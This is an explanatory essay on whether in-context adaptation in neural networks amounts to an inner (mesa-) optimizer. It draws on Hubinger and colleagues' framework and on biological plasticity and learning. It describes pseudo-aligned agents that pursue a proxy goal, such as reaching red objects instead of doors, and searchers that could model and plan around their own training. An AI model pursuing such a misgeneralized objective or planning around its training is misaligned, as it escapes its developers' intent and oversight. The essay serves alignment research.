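# When a neural network's adaptive behaviour counts as an inner optimizer with its own objective

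## What an inner optimizer is, and why adaptation raises the question

An inner optimizer is a trained neural network that itself carries out optimization, meaning that it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well by some criterion of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea its current form and the name "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below". The idea concerns AI safety researchers because engineers choose the criterion used in training but not the criterion, if any, that the trained network follows, and the two may differ. It is hard to tell whether a given network has such a criterion at all, and harder when the network changes its behaviour as it runs, as present-day language models do all the time.

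### Training, weights and activations

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the network has to turn them into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. To train it, engineers define a cost function, which measures how wrong its answers are on labelled pictures, and then adjust the network's numbers to reduce this error. The usual method, gradient descent, does this in many small steps. Hanada remarks that this is conceptually no different from fitting a line to points on a graph.

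A neural network's weights are its adjustable numbers. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the temporary values the network computes as it turns each input into an output. A cat-and-dog classifier computes new activations for every picture, but it gives the same picture the same answer no matter which pictures came before.

A language model predicts how a piece of text, the prompt, continues. Suppose the prompt consists of three sums, 2 # 3 = 10, 4 # 4 = 16 and 7 # 2 = 18, followed by the unfinished line 7 # 3 =. The examples fit the rule "add the two numbers and double the result", and a capable model will answer 20 without being retrained. The activations produced by the examples change what the network computes when it reaches the last line. Without the examples, nothing in the prompt would indicate 20, and a new prompt can give # a different meaning.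 This is in-context adaptation, a change in a network's behaviour that comes from its input or recent history while its weights stay fixed.

Most researchers call this adaptation "in-context learning". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studied it in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, typically by putting between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task into the prompt. Performance generally rose with the number of examples, and on the simple task of removing stray symbols from a word, it rose more steeply in larger models. The paper describes an outer loop, in which training slowly builds up a range of skills, and an inner loop, in which the model adapts to the task at hand within a single run over a prompt. A footnote leaves open whether the inner loop learns a new task from scratch or only recognizes a pattern familiar from training, so "adaptation"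 is a safer word than "learning". The phenomenon is not limited to one architecture, and *Nested Learning* (2025) applies the term "in-context learning" to any model that adapts to its context.

A correct answer does not show how a model arrived at it. In the example above, a model that copied the result of the nearest line would answer 18. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models copy a nearby example in this way or combine information from the whole prompt. Of 17 models, about a third preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference, and the rest preferred the answer that followed the rule. Models therefore use prompts in at least two ways, and a theory that fits one need not fit the other.

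### Search on the inside

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The options may be outputs, policies, plans or strategies. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible settings of the weights for ones that improve the score. A planning program qualifies too, because it searches through possible courses of action for those that do well. An image classifier generally does not qualify. Training has optimized it to make few errors, but it computes its answer without searching among alternatives.

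On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results are not enough. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no algorithm. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water.

The example comes from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* by Filan, who gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. Filan argued against a tempting definition, on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity comes out much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap meets this definition. Filan conceded that the cap is not a very compelling counterexample, since "rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than "optimizer" does, and added one that is harder to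 dismiss. A liver is complicated, and without a working one Filan would be dead and earning nothing. The definition therefore implies that Filan's liver optimizes Filan's bank balance, which seems plainly wrong.

Filan also had a practical reason for wanting a definition. He wanted one that an engineer could apply to an algorithm before running it, partly to avoid running a system that might steer the world towards bad outcomes. Hubinger gave a related reason in 2021 on AXRP, the podcast Filan hosts. Two networks can behave identically throughout training even though one searches for ways to reach an objective and the other has only heuristics, or rules of thumb. They may then behave very differently in situations that training did not cover. Predicting which of the two a training process will produce therefore requires considering the algorithms themselves, for instance how simple each one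 is and how readily gradient descent arrives at it.

Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, and that researchers could say very little about the internals of networks. Hubinger agreed with both points. The definition therefore names a property that matters for safety but is difficult to check. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. In a later review of the bottle-cap post, Filan knew of no definition that would let someone tell from a system's mechanism whether it is an optimizer. When Filan asked how often the networks people train are inner optimizers, Hubinger first said "I have no idea", then guessed that most were not.

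### Whose objective

Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the score it improves the base objective. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the criterion it uses to choose among its options is the inner objective, which they call the "mesa-objective". The inner optimizer is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a small agent inside it.

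On the simplifying assumption that the inner optimizer finds the best policy by its own lights, they write the relation between the two objectives as

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\big],\qquad \pi_{\theta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights and π is a policy, a rule that turns situations into actions. The right-hand equation describes the network, which, given its weights, adopts the policy that does best on the inner objective. The left-hand equation describes training, which selects the weights whose policy does best on the base objective. The inner objective affects this selection only through the policy it leads to, so any inner objective that produces good enough behaviour in training will survive it.

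The behavioural objective, by contrast, is the one an observer would infer from a system's behaviour, given a perfect method for inferring goals from behaviour. Arguably everything has one, even a bottle cap, if only the trivial objective that assigns 1 to whatever it does and 0 to anything else. A system can have an interesting behavioural objective without having an inner one. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. They look as if they are trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that they contain mostly heuristics, which training selected because they win games, and no coherent objective.

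Inner alignment is agreement between the inner objective and the base objective. Outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues call an inner optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere, and robustly aligned if the agreement also holds in new conditions.

In their example, an agent in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. The agent is then placed in a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It may go to a blue door, which would be robust alignment, or it may fail to find its way anywhere. It may also navigate skilfully to a red object that is not a door. This last result is troubling because the agent can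 still navigate well in the new maze but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

Jan Leike's *What is inner alignment?* describes a 2021 experiment in which Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes, rewarding it for reaching a yellow gem. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it consistently went for the star. Leike counts this as inner misalignment. Under the 2019 definition, the choice alone doesn't establish that, because an agent with no internal search, only a trained tendency to move towards yellow, could make the same choice.

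### Between a plant and a person

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to explain how one optimizer can produce another. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for their genetic fitness. Most organisms, they write, are not "trying" to achieve anything. Plants, for example, just carry out heuristics that evolution has already selected. Human behaviour comes partly from goal-directed optimization in the brain, so people can do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers, and can act against the objective of genetic fitness, as when they decide not to have children.

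A toy model later in the paper gives a reason for the difference. Let P be the total optimization power of the base optimizer, in bits, where one bit is enough to cut a space of candidate policies in half. The environment comes in N versions, and each needs its own policy. The base optimizer can spend an amount f(x) on building a system that performs x bits of optimization on the spot, and must spread what remains over all N versions, so that each version receives

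$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a system that can do 10 bits of its own optimization uses 400 of those bits. With 10 versions, ready-made heuristics get 100 bits per version, while the self-optimizing system gets 60 plus its own 10, so the heuristics do better. With 1,000 versions, the heuristics get 1 bit per version and the self-optimizing system gets 10.6, so greater variety favours the system that optimizes for itself. The natural world is extremely varied, so on this model a plant's built-in policies have to be very simple, whereas "animals with nervous systems" can do some optimizing of their own.

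That phrase covers far more than humans. A rat that learns to press a lever for food has a nervous system, and so does a water flea, which grows armour when chemical traces of a predator reach it. The paper gives no way to tell whether either animal searches through options for one that scores well. Hubinger and colleagues do present the comparison as an "evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive close scrutiny, and on AXRP Hubinger called humans a "relatively non-central" example of an inner optimizer. But the analogy fixes only the two ends of a range, and an adapting network falls somewhere between them. Unlike the cat-and-dog classifier, it behaves differently depending on what has just happened to it, but that does not show that it searches for anything.

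Suppose that # in the toy model could stand for any of 1,024 rules, and that three examples exclude all but one. The network has in effect halved the field ten times, which is ten bits of work. Yet it may have done so only by fitting the evidence, without ranking any outcome above another. Part of the disagreement is whether fit to the examples is itself an objective. *When Context Sticks* (2026) treats the network as "a learned inner-loop optimizer" that revises its hypothesis with each new piece of text, but also cites work that explains the same behaviour as a form of Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities on evidence. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanisms behind this behaviour as "still largely unknown".

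People were already disagreeing about this in 2020, in the comments on a forum post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. The post reported that DeepMind researchers had used reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, to train a network with memory on a series of related tasks. The network kept improving even with its weights fixed, and Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research there, described a second learning algorithm emerging "out of thin air". One reader took this as evidence that inner optimizers are likely and hard to avoid. Another called it "extremely basic RL theory", because an agent that cannot observe everything it needs must base its actions on what it has observed so far. A third thought the result wasn't evidence either way, because it didn't show anything about the network's internal structure.

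Most positions fall under four views. On the internal-search view, which keeps the 2019 definition, an adapting network is an inner optimizer only if it searches through options and scores them against an objective represented inside it. On the learning-rule view, a network qualifies if its activations carry out a procedure that improves behaviour with experience, much as training does by changing the weights. On the mere-response view, adaptation is only what any good policy does when the right action depends on past observations, and is no reason to suppose a further objective. On the disturbance view, the test is whether the network still brings about the same outcome when something pushes it off course, whatever the mechanism.

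## Plasticity, reaction norms and learning in biology

The four views disagree about when a system with fixed weights does more than respond to its circumstances. Biologists face a similar question, because an organism's genes also stay fixed while its body and behaviour change with its environment, a capacity they call phenotypic plasticity. *Beyond reaction norms* (Dupont, Thierry and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the ability of one genotype to produce different phenotypes across a range of environmental conditions. A genotype is an organism's genetic make-up, and a phenotype is any trait that results, from the length of a spine to a way of feeding. Not every trait is plastic, and *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods* (Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto, 2019) gives the example of stripes, which all zebras have.

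In-context adaptation resembles plasticity if we treat the weights as the genes, the input as the environment, and the network's behaviour as the phenotype. The more common comparison of weights to synapses, the connections between nerve cells, is misleading here because a rat's synapses change within its lifetime as it learns, much as activations change within a single run of a network.

### Reaction norms

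A genotype's reaction norm is the function that maps each environment to the phenotype the genotype produces there. On a graph, the horizontal axis shows the environment and the vertical axis shows the trait. Lafuente and Beldade (2019), in *Genomics of Developmental Plasticity in Animals*, describe the common shapes. A flat line means the environment doesn't affect the trait. A sloping line means a gradual response, such as the effect of temperature on insect body size. A step means a switch between distinct forms, as in honey bees, where only larvae that eat large amounts of royal jelly become queens.

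Two numbers describe a straight reaction norm. The elevation is the value of the trait in the average environment, and the slope is how much the trait changes for each unit of change in the environment. Suppose a bird spends 20 minutes of every hour looking for food when prey quality is average, and 5 minutes more for each step up in quality. Its reaction norm has an elevation of 20 and a slope of 5. A bird with a slope of zero would search for the same time whatever the prey quality.

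These numbers summarize behaviour and need not correspond to separate parts of the animal. *Estimating (Non)Linear Selection on Reaction Norms* points out that conclusions about slopes depend on where researchers place the zero of the environmental axis, and that the same mechanisms may regulate both elevation and slope. It also notes that for many traits biologists have found mechanisms that control plasticity independently of the average. A reaction norm is therefore a little like the behavioural objective in the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, because an observer can always draw one but has to look inside the organism to find out what produces it.

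The cue that triggers a response may also differ from what makes the response useful. Lafuente and Beldade describe an African butterfly, *Bicyclus anynana*, in which the temperature during development determines the adult's colouring. Temperature matters mainly because it predicts how much foliage there will be in the coming season, and so which colouring will hide the butterfly from predators. Evolution has built in the link between temperature and foliage, so the butterfly needs no information about foliage itself. If the climate changed so that temperature no longer predicted foliage, a butterfly would still develop the colouring that used to suit that temperature. The maze agent that had encountered only red doors is in much the same position.

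Biologists call plastic changes that last for life developmental plasticity, and reversible ones activational plasticity. Chiappa (2025) explains in *Reflections on the Role of Differentiation Processes in Forming Behavioral Phenotypes* that, for behaviour, developmental plasticity shapes a network of nerve cells, while activational plasticity switches on a network that already exists. Chiappa doubts that the distinction is worth keeping, since every trait develops through an organism's continuing interaction with its surroundings. Most real cases fall between the extremes. In-context adaptation is close to the activational end, because the network already exists and a new prompt removes the effects of the old one.

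In *Plasticity as a developing trait*, Del Giudice (2015) argues that early experience can set how strongly an animal responds to conditions later in life, changing the slope of its reaction norm. In Del Giudice's simulation, animals did best if they used an early cue to correct a later one that was not fully reliable. An instruction at the top of a prompt may work similarly when it changes how a model responds to the examples below it.

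### Learning as plasticity with a history

An ordinary reaction norm does not depend on the order of experiences. Under such a norm, a bird that meets poor, rich and average prey responds to each type the same way, whatever order it meets them in. Wright, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *A reaction norm framework for the evolution of learning*, propose that learning is the kind of plasticity in which order matters. On their account, an animal learns when its behaviour depends on a cumulative, ordered series of past experiences, whose effects it carries forward in some internal state. They represent this by adding an axis that counts earlier exposures, with zero at the first encounter, when the animal has no experience to draw on.

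Their worked example is habituation, the fading of a response to something that turns out to be harmless. A bird hesitates before approaching a familiar feeding place because a strange object stands beside it, and hesitates less each time it returns. For this they write

$$\log(y_{ij})=\beta_0+I_{0j}+(\beta_1+I_{1j})X_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

Here yᵢⱼ is the delay before bird j approaches on occasion i. If the delay shrinks by the same proportion with each exposure, its logarithm falls in a straight line. β₀ is the population's average starting point, and I₀ⱼ is bird j's deviation from it. Xᵢⱼ is the number of times the bird has already met the object. β₁ is the average change with each exposure, which is negative if the birds habituate, and I₁ⱼ is bird j's deviation from that rate. eᵢⱼ is the variation the other terms don't explain.

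Suppose the average bird waits 80 seconds at first and β₁ is −0.69, which halves the delay with each exposure. It then waits 40, 20 and 10 seconds on the next three. A bird with the same starting point and an I₁ⱼ of 0.35 has a slope of −0.34, so it habituates more slowly and waits about 57, 41 and 29 seconds.

A longer version of the equation adds two terms for each animal's early experience of predators, X₂ⱼ. The term β₂X₂ⱼ allows animals that met predators when young to start from a different level, and β₁₂X₁ᵢⱼX₂ⱼ, where X₁ᵢⱼ is again the number of exposures, allows them to habituate at a different rate. Forgetting needs a separate axis, the time between exposures, because animals can learn and forget at quite different speeds. A young animal that imprints on its kin usually needs only one or two exposures and forgets little, whereas habituation takes many exposures and wears off as the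 gaps between them grow.

Wright and colleagues list six ways in which learning can alter an ordinary reaction norm, several of which may happen at once. Learning can raise or lower the whole reaction norm. For example, the smallest nestling in a brood begs more than the largest at any level of food intake, apparently because it has learned that it must compete harder. Learning can also make the line steeper, as when low-ranking animals learn to adjust their aggression more closely to the rank of the animals they meet. It can improve the animal's estimate of its environment or its skill in carrying out the response, both without changing the line. Skill may improve in this way when older birds that help at a nest get better at finding suitable prey. Learning can extend the line into new conditions, as when Japanese macaques began to wash the sand off sweet potatoes. Finally, laboratory training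 can create a reaction norm that the animal would never have needed in nature, such as pecking faster at a green key than at a yellow one.

The macaques' washing and the trained pecking require trial and error, but an animal can improve its estimate of the environment without comparing actions.

The framework also breaks learning into two steps. Past experience changes an internal state, and that state then determines the response through an ordinary reaction norm, with the state on the horizontal axis. The state can be memory, but it can also be energy reserves, hormones or growth. The same mathematics therefore covers acclimation to heat and acquired immunity, and it applies to plants as well as animals. In a language model, the corresponding state would be the activations produced by earlier text.

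Wright and colleagues deliberately focus on what an adjustment is good for and mostly leave aside the mechanism that produces it. A bird that searches through its options and a bird that follows a fixed rule could have identical learning reaction norms, so this broad framework alone is not enough to tell whether either bird is an optimizer in the 2019 sense.

### A simple learning rule, and when memory evolves

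A learning rule specifies how each experience changes the internal state. One of the simplest takes its name from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner:

$$V \leftarrow V + a(r-V)$$

V is the current estimate, r is what the animal has just observed, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the estimate moves towards the observation. Suppose a is 0.5, V starts at 0, and the animal observes r = 1 every time. The first observation moves V halfway to 1, to 0.5. The second closes half of the remaining gap, taking V to 0.75, and the third takes it to 0.875. The changes get smaller because the gap between V and r shrinks.

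Under this rule, the estimate depends on the order of the observations. With a at 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, an animal that observes 1 and then 0 ends with an estimate of 0.25, while one that observes 0 and then 1 ends with 0.5. Older observations have less weight. The latest has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth.

The arithmetic does not determine what r stands for. If r is the food that follows a press on a lever, V measures how good it is to press, and an animal with two levers could use it to choose between them. If r is the temperature, V is only an estimate of the temperature, and a high value is no better than a low one. The same rule can therefore be part of a system that evaluates outcomes or of one that only tracks the world.

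Wright and colleagues simulated how learning evolves in populations of 200 asexual individuals over 1,000 generations. Each individual made 50 decisions in its lifetime, and did better at each one the more closely its phenotype matched the current environment. It could not observe the environment directly, so it had to rely on an imperfect cue and its memory of earlier cues.

Three genes evolved. The first set the slope of the reaction norm, where 0 meant no response and 1 gave the closest match to the perceived environment. The second set the weight the individual gave to memory, with the rest going to the current cue. The third set its sampling effort, the effort it put into reading the current cue accurately. Steeper slopes, more memory and more sampling all carried a penalty. Wright and colleagues then varied how reliable the cues were and how strongly the environment was autocorrelated,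 meaning how closely its state at one decision resembled its state at the previous one.

Memory evolved only in strongly autocorrelated environments, where past conditions predict present ones well, and it reached its highest levels where current cues were rather unreliable. When cue reliability was 0.5, plasticity evolved only if autocorrelation was above 0.5, because individuals could then use memory to make up for the poor cue. Without memory, their information was too weak to be worth responding to. Sampling effort mostly rose and fell with the slope, but when sampling reduced fitness only slightly, effort dropped again at the highest reliabilities because individuals needed little sampling to read a very reliable cue.

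Evidence from birds fits this result. Parents adjust how much food they bring to the nest according to how much their young demanded on up to two earlier visits. In species where helpers also feed the brood, demand on one visit is a poorer guide to demand on the next, and the birds use only the most recent visit. Wright and colleagues also cite selection experiments on fruit flies by Dunlap and Stephens, in which learning evolved only when cues were reliable enough and the environment was autocorrelated enough.

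The simulated individuals learn, by Wright and colleagues' definition, but they never try out different phenotypes to see which works best, and they have no measure of how well they are doing. Fitness affects only which of them reproduce. The population evolves a way of combining old information with new. By the same reasoning, a network that comes to use its past because its training environment kept changing need not have an objective of its own. This bears on experiments with transformers (the networks behind most language models) trained in stable and changing environments.

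### How long one event lasts

Whether a behaviour counts as learning also depends on how finely the observer divides time. Wright and colleagues call each unit of time a "time event". A response to anything within the current event is ordinary plasticity, while learning requires earlier events to affect the behaviour.

Whether a behaviour counts as learning can depend on how we divide it into events. Suppose a bird lands on a patch of ground, pecks for a while and leaves when food becomes scarce. If we treat the whole visit as one event, the bird samples the patch and responds to its present richness, which involves no learning. If we treat each peck as an event, the bird has learned, because it builds up its estimate of the patch's richness from a series of successes and failures. Ecologists who study when birds lay their eggs usually treat a whole breeding season as one event, even though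 day length and food supply change throughout it.

The same difficulty arises with the prompt that gave # a meaning through three worked sums. If the whole prompt is one event, it is the present environment, and the answer 20 is the network's response to it. If each sum is an event, the network has had three experiences and then faces a test. Wright and colleagues advise researchers to set the length of an event by the number of separate decisions an organism makes. A language model predicts the next piece of text at every point along the prompt, which favours the finer division, but someone interested only in the final answer could defend the coarser one. Because the network's computation is the same either way, the word "learning" alone can't settle a dispute between the learning-rule view and the mere-response view. Settling it requires facts about what the network carries forward and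 what changes it.

Slow responses make it even harder to tell plasticity from learning. Dupont and colleagues point out that every plastic response takes time, because an organism has to detect a cue, pass on a signal and then alter its tissues or behaviour. Biologists who measure a trait only once can miss this delay. If a spine grows for days in response to a constant cue, longer exposure produces a longer spine. On a graph, that could look like cumulative learning, even if the animal keeps no record of separate experiences.

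### Responding to cues and selecting among variants

Frankenhuis and colleagues also divide plasticity into cue-driven plasticity and developmental selection. In cue-driven plasticity, evolution has already supplied the response that suits each condition. The organism may learn a lot in finding out which condition it is in, but it does not learn which response is best there. In developmental selection, a term they credit to Snell-Rood's *Selective processes in development* (2012), the organism produces variants and keeps those that work, so the consequences of past phenotypes shape later ones.

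Frank had developed a mathematical treatment of the idea in the 1990s. *Developmental selection and self-organization* (Frank, 1997) separates such a process into generative rules, which create variation, and selective filters, which move the variants towards a target design. The variants may be lineages of cells in a growing body. Frank argues in *The design of adaptive systems* (1997) that they may also be behaviours, and treats trial-and-error learning as a kind of evolution inside the organism.

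Frank's second paper borrows from genetics the theorem that selection improves performance at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose an animal has three equally common behaviours that score 1, 2 and 3, and that each becomes more common in proportion to its score. The average score rises by a sixth, from 2 to about 2.33. One sixth is also the variance of the three scores when each is divided by their average. If all three scored 2, the variance would be zero and the average would not change. Improvement also tends to shrink as competition grows or the environment changes.

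In Frank's account, genes control both the generator and the filter, so evolution shapes the filter, which in turn shapes behaviour. This resembles the relation between a base optimizer and an inner one, except that the filter need not be an objective that the organism represents or consults.

Snell-Rood's *Exploration in Development* describes "phenotype sampling" as a pattern common to muscle growth, learning and acquired immunity. Producing more variants improves an individual's chance of ending up with a phenotype that suits its surroundings, but it takes time and energy and requires machinery to process the results.

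Frankenhuis and colleagues set out when each arrangement should evolve. If the environment hardly changes over generations, fixed traits are enough. If it takes one of a few forms, evolution may favour a permanent switch when the form usually lasts throughout a life, or a reversible one when it changes within a life. Developmental selection becomes worthwhile when the environment is too varied for evolution to prepare a response to everything, provided that situations recur often enough for the organism to learn from them and that trying things out is not too dangerous. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues led to a similar conclusion, but it did not include the harm from mistakes made while trying things out.

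Developmental selection also needs a way to tell good results from bad within one lifetime, because an animal must choose where to look for food before it can know how many descendants it will leave. In animals with nervous systems, reward systems provide an evaluation signal, an internal quantity that marks outcomes as better or worse and changes later behaviour. This signal differs from fitness, and the connection between them may be hard to see. Frankenhuis and colleagues cite computer experiments in which the reward system that best promoted reproduction depended closely on the agent's abilities and on the environments it was likely to meet.

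Wright and colleagues' distinction between learning and other plasticity does not match this one. The individuals in their simulation learn from the past but are still entirely cue-driven, because evolution has fixed how they respond to any given estimate of their environment.

### Five cases

Any criterion for an inner optimizer has to give some verdict on the following cases.

| Case | What drives the change | Depends on a sequence of past experiences within one life? | Produces variants and keeps the better ones? |
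|---|---|---|---|
| A water flea grows a helmet | Chemicals from a predator | No | No |
| *E. coli* switches on maltose genes | Lactose, which usually precedes maltose | No | No |
| A stickleback habituates to a new place | Repeated harmless exposure | Yes | No |
| The immune system selects antibodies | Foreign molecules that some cells bind | Yes | Yes, among cells |
| A rat learns to press a lever | Food that follows the press | Yes | Yes, among actions |

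Water fleas (*Daphnia*) have receptors for kairomones, chemicals that predators release into the water. Dupont and colleagues describe how nerve and hormone signals then change which genes are active, and the growing animal develops a helmet or permanent spines. *Plasticity via feedback reduces the cost of developmental instability* uses water fleas to illustrate the simplest mechanism for plasticity, in which an individual senses a signal and responds to it. Water fleas also respond to chemicals from crushed members of their own species. The process does not depend on whether a helmet has ever saved the flea that wears it.

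The bacterium *E. coli* is harder to describe without suggesting foresight. As it passes through the gut, it meets the sugar lactose and, about three hours later, another sugar, maltose. Lactose switches on the genes for digesting lactose and, more weakly, those for digesting maltose, so the bacterium is partly ready when maltose arrives. *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) compares this response to Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one stimulus precedes another. Maltose does not switch on the lactose genes because, as *Biological Prescience* explains, they become active only when lactose is present.

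Pavlov's dogs learned their association during their own lives, whereas an *E. coli* bacterium inherits its association and can prepare for maltose the first time it meets lactose. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* notes that *E. coli* has no neurons, so a response of this kind should arise through genetic or epigenetic changes. When researchers grew *E. coli* in constant lactose, natural selection removed the early response. *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* takes this loss as a sign that preparing for maltose has a disadvantage. The lineage adapted to constant lactose, but each bacterium had only the response it inherited.

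A stickleback, a small fish, adjusts within its own life by exploring a strange but harmless place less and less as it returns to it. Wright and colleagues report genetic differences among sticklebacks both in how active they are at first and in how fast they habituate. Fish that lived with a threat of predators when young tend to be more active on average and to habituate more slowly. To habituate, a fish must retain something from one exposure to the next, but it need not compare different ways of exploring and keep the best. Frankenhuis and colleagues mention that sticklebacks do make such comparisons with food, learning to process it more efficiently by trying different behaviours and continuing with those that work best. The same animal can therefore adjust one behaviour by comparing alternatives and another without doing so.

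The immune system selects among variants without any behaviour. White blood cells called B cells carry antibodies of many shapes. When a foreign molecule enters the body, the cells whose antibodies happen to bind it multiply. Their descendants vary slightly, and those that bind more tightly multiply more. Some persist for years, so the body responds faster to the same infection later. Frank (1996), in *The design of natural and artificial adaptive systems*, attributes the immune system's powers of recognition to this programmed variation and selection within each individual.

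How tightly a cell's antibody binds serves as its score, but no cell represents tight binding as a goal, and the "search" takes place across a population of cells, most of which fail. A high score also doesn't always match what evolution favours. An antibody that binds the body's own tissue can score well and cause disease, although the body can remove many of the cells that make such antibodies.

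A hungry rat may first press a lever by accident. If food arrives, the rat presses more often. If r in the Rescorla–Wagner rule is the food and V is the value of pressing, three rewarded presses raise V from 0 to 0.875, as in the example above. This process strengthens whatever behaviour comes before food, whether or not it caused the food to arrive. Wright and colleagues mention B. F. Skinner's 1948 report of "superstitions", in which animals began bobbing their heads or turning anticlockwise as they tried to get food.

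The rat's lever press could come from either model-free or model-based learning, terms that Frankenhuis and colleagues use for reinforcement learning algorithms. A model-free learner improves its choices from the results of actions it has taken. A model-based learner also has a model of its surroundings, which it can use to evaluate actions without taking them. The model-based learner is much closer to the internal search in the 2019 definition, but both would press the lever during training. To tell them apart, experimenters make the food unattractive to the rat and then watch whether it keeps pressing.

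## The view that only internal search for a represented objective counts

On the internal-search view, a network counts as an inner optimizer only if it meets both requirements of the 2019 definition, search and a represented objective, however well it adapts without them. The distinction is roughly the one between a rat that presses a lever out of habit and a rat that presses it to get food. If experimenters make the food unattractive, the first rat keeps pressing, at least for a while, and the second stops.

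### Why insist on search

Suppose training gives a delivery robot a stored route between every pair of rooms in a building. If builders close a corridor, every stored route through it becomes useless. A robot with a floor plan, a stored destination and a procedure for comparing routes can instead go through the loading bay, although training never rewarded going there. If its stored destination is the wrong room, it will find new routes to that room just as reliably. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that a searching network only has to find a good action for the case at hand, whereas training has to supply heuristics that work in every case and can correct them only after the network has acted.

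The same reasoning suggests when training should produce search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a searcher. For a long maze, a list of every turn takes much more space than a general method for finding paths, so a training process that favours short programs might produce a searcher even if it only ever used one maze. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage search, since ready-made heuristics are faster. They expect memory to favour search, because it lets a network save intermediate results.

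The strict criterion also makes the objective a fact about the mechanism. The maze agent's behaviour in training fitted both "reach a door" and "reach something red". If the agent searches, it uses one of these objectives to score its routes even before anyone shows it a blue door, and an engineer with good enough tools could find out which. If the agent has only a tendency to move towards red, there may be no such fact to find.

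This argument depends on the assumption that a system that searches will have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the assumption reasonable, but concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having a coherent objective.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski objected that people were using "optimization" for two different things, selection and control. A selection process, such as an algorithm that looks for good settings of a network's weights, tries an option, gets a score for it and tries another. Earlier attempts do not change how good later options are, and only the final choice matters. Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which takes one path through the world. Every turn affects which turns are possible next, and the missile can't go back and try again.

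A system that searches for a way to meet its objective and one that doesn't can produce the same result. Suppose a room is at 17°C and the target is 20°C. A thermostat runs the heater until its sensor reads 20°C. A planner with a model of the room predicts that 10 minutes of heating would bring the room to 18.5°C, 20 minutes to 20°C and 30 minutes to 21.5°C, and chooses 20 minutes. Both devices store the number 20, but only the planner compares options, so only the planner is an optimizer as "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) defines the term. The thermostat may still do better if someone opens a window, because it keeps checking the temperature.

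Demski arranges several systems by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no sensors. A plant is like a very complex thermostat, with no obvious place where it stores a target. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is going, but it probably calculates its course from a formula, so it could use a represented objective and still fail the 2019 definition because it doesn't search. A chess program controls its side of the game by searching through possible moves, and search is the best way engineers know to build a powerful controller. Demski thinks that systems start to look like agents somewhere before the chess program, and that leaving out control "isn't obviously right".

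The boundary between selection and control is not sharp. Consider the case of a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The machines stay the same whatever the gambler does, as in selection, but each pull wins or loses real money, so Demski counts this as control. Demski also suggests that the distinction may partly depend on how a system is analysed, since a chess program looks like a controller to someone watching the game and like a selection process to someone reading the code.

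In 2020 Demski applied the distinction to trained networks, separating inner searchers from inner controllers, which steer by simple heuristics as a thermostat does. Searchers seemed more worrying in one respect, because they could model the world, including their own training, and plan around it. But Demski warned that a solution covering only searchers might not solve the problem in practice, because a controller can follow the same policy as a searcher without searching.

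### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) explains how that is possible. Direct optimization works out an answer afresh for each problem. Amortized optimization collects solved problems in advance, fits a function that maps problems to answers, and afterwards only has to apply the function. The name comes from accounting, because the high cost of training is spread over many cheap uses. In symbols, the two are

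$$z^{*}=\arg\max_{z}\,U(x,z)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\sum_{i}L\big(f_{\phi}(x_i),\,z_i\big)$$

On the left, x is the problem, z is a possible answer and U is its score. The direct optimizer searches for the answer with the highest score. On the right, each xᵢ is a training problem with solution zᵢ, f is a function with adjustable numbers φ, and L measures the error in its answers. This second optimization happens during training. When a new problem x arrives, the system computes f(x) without evaluating U.

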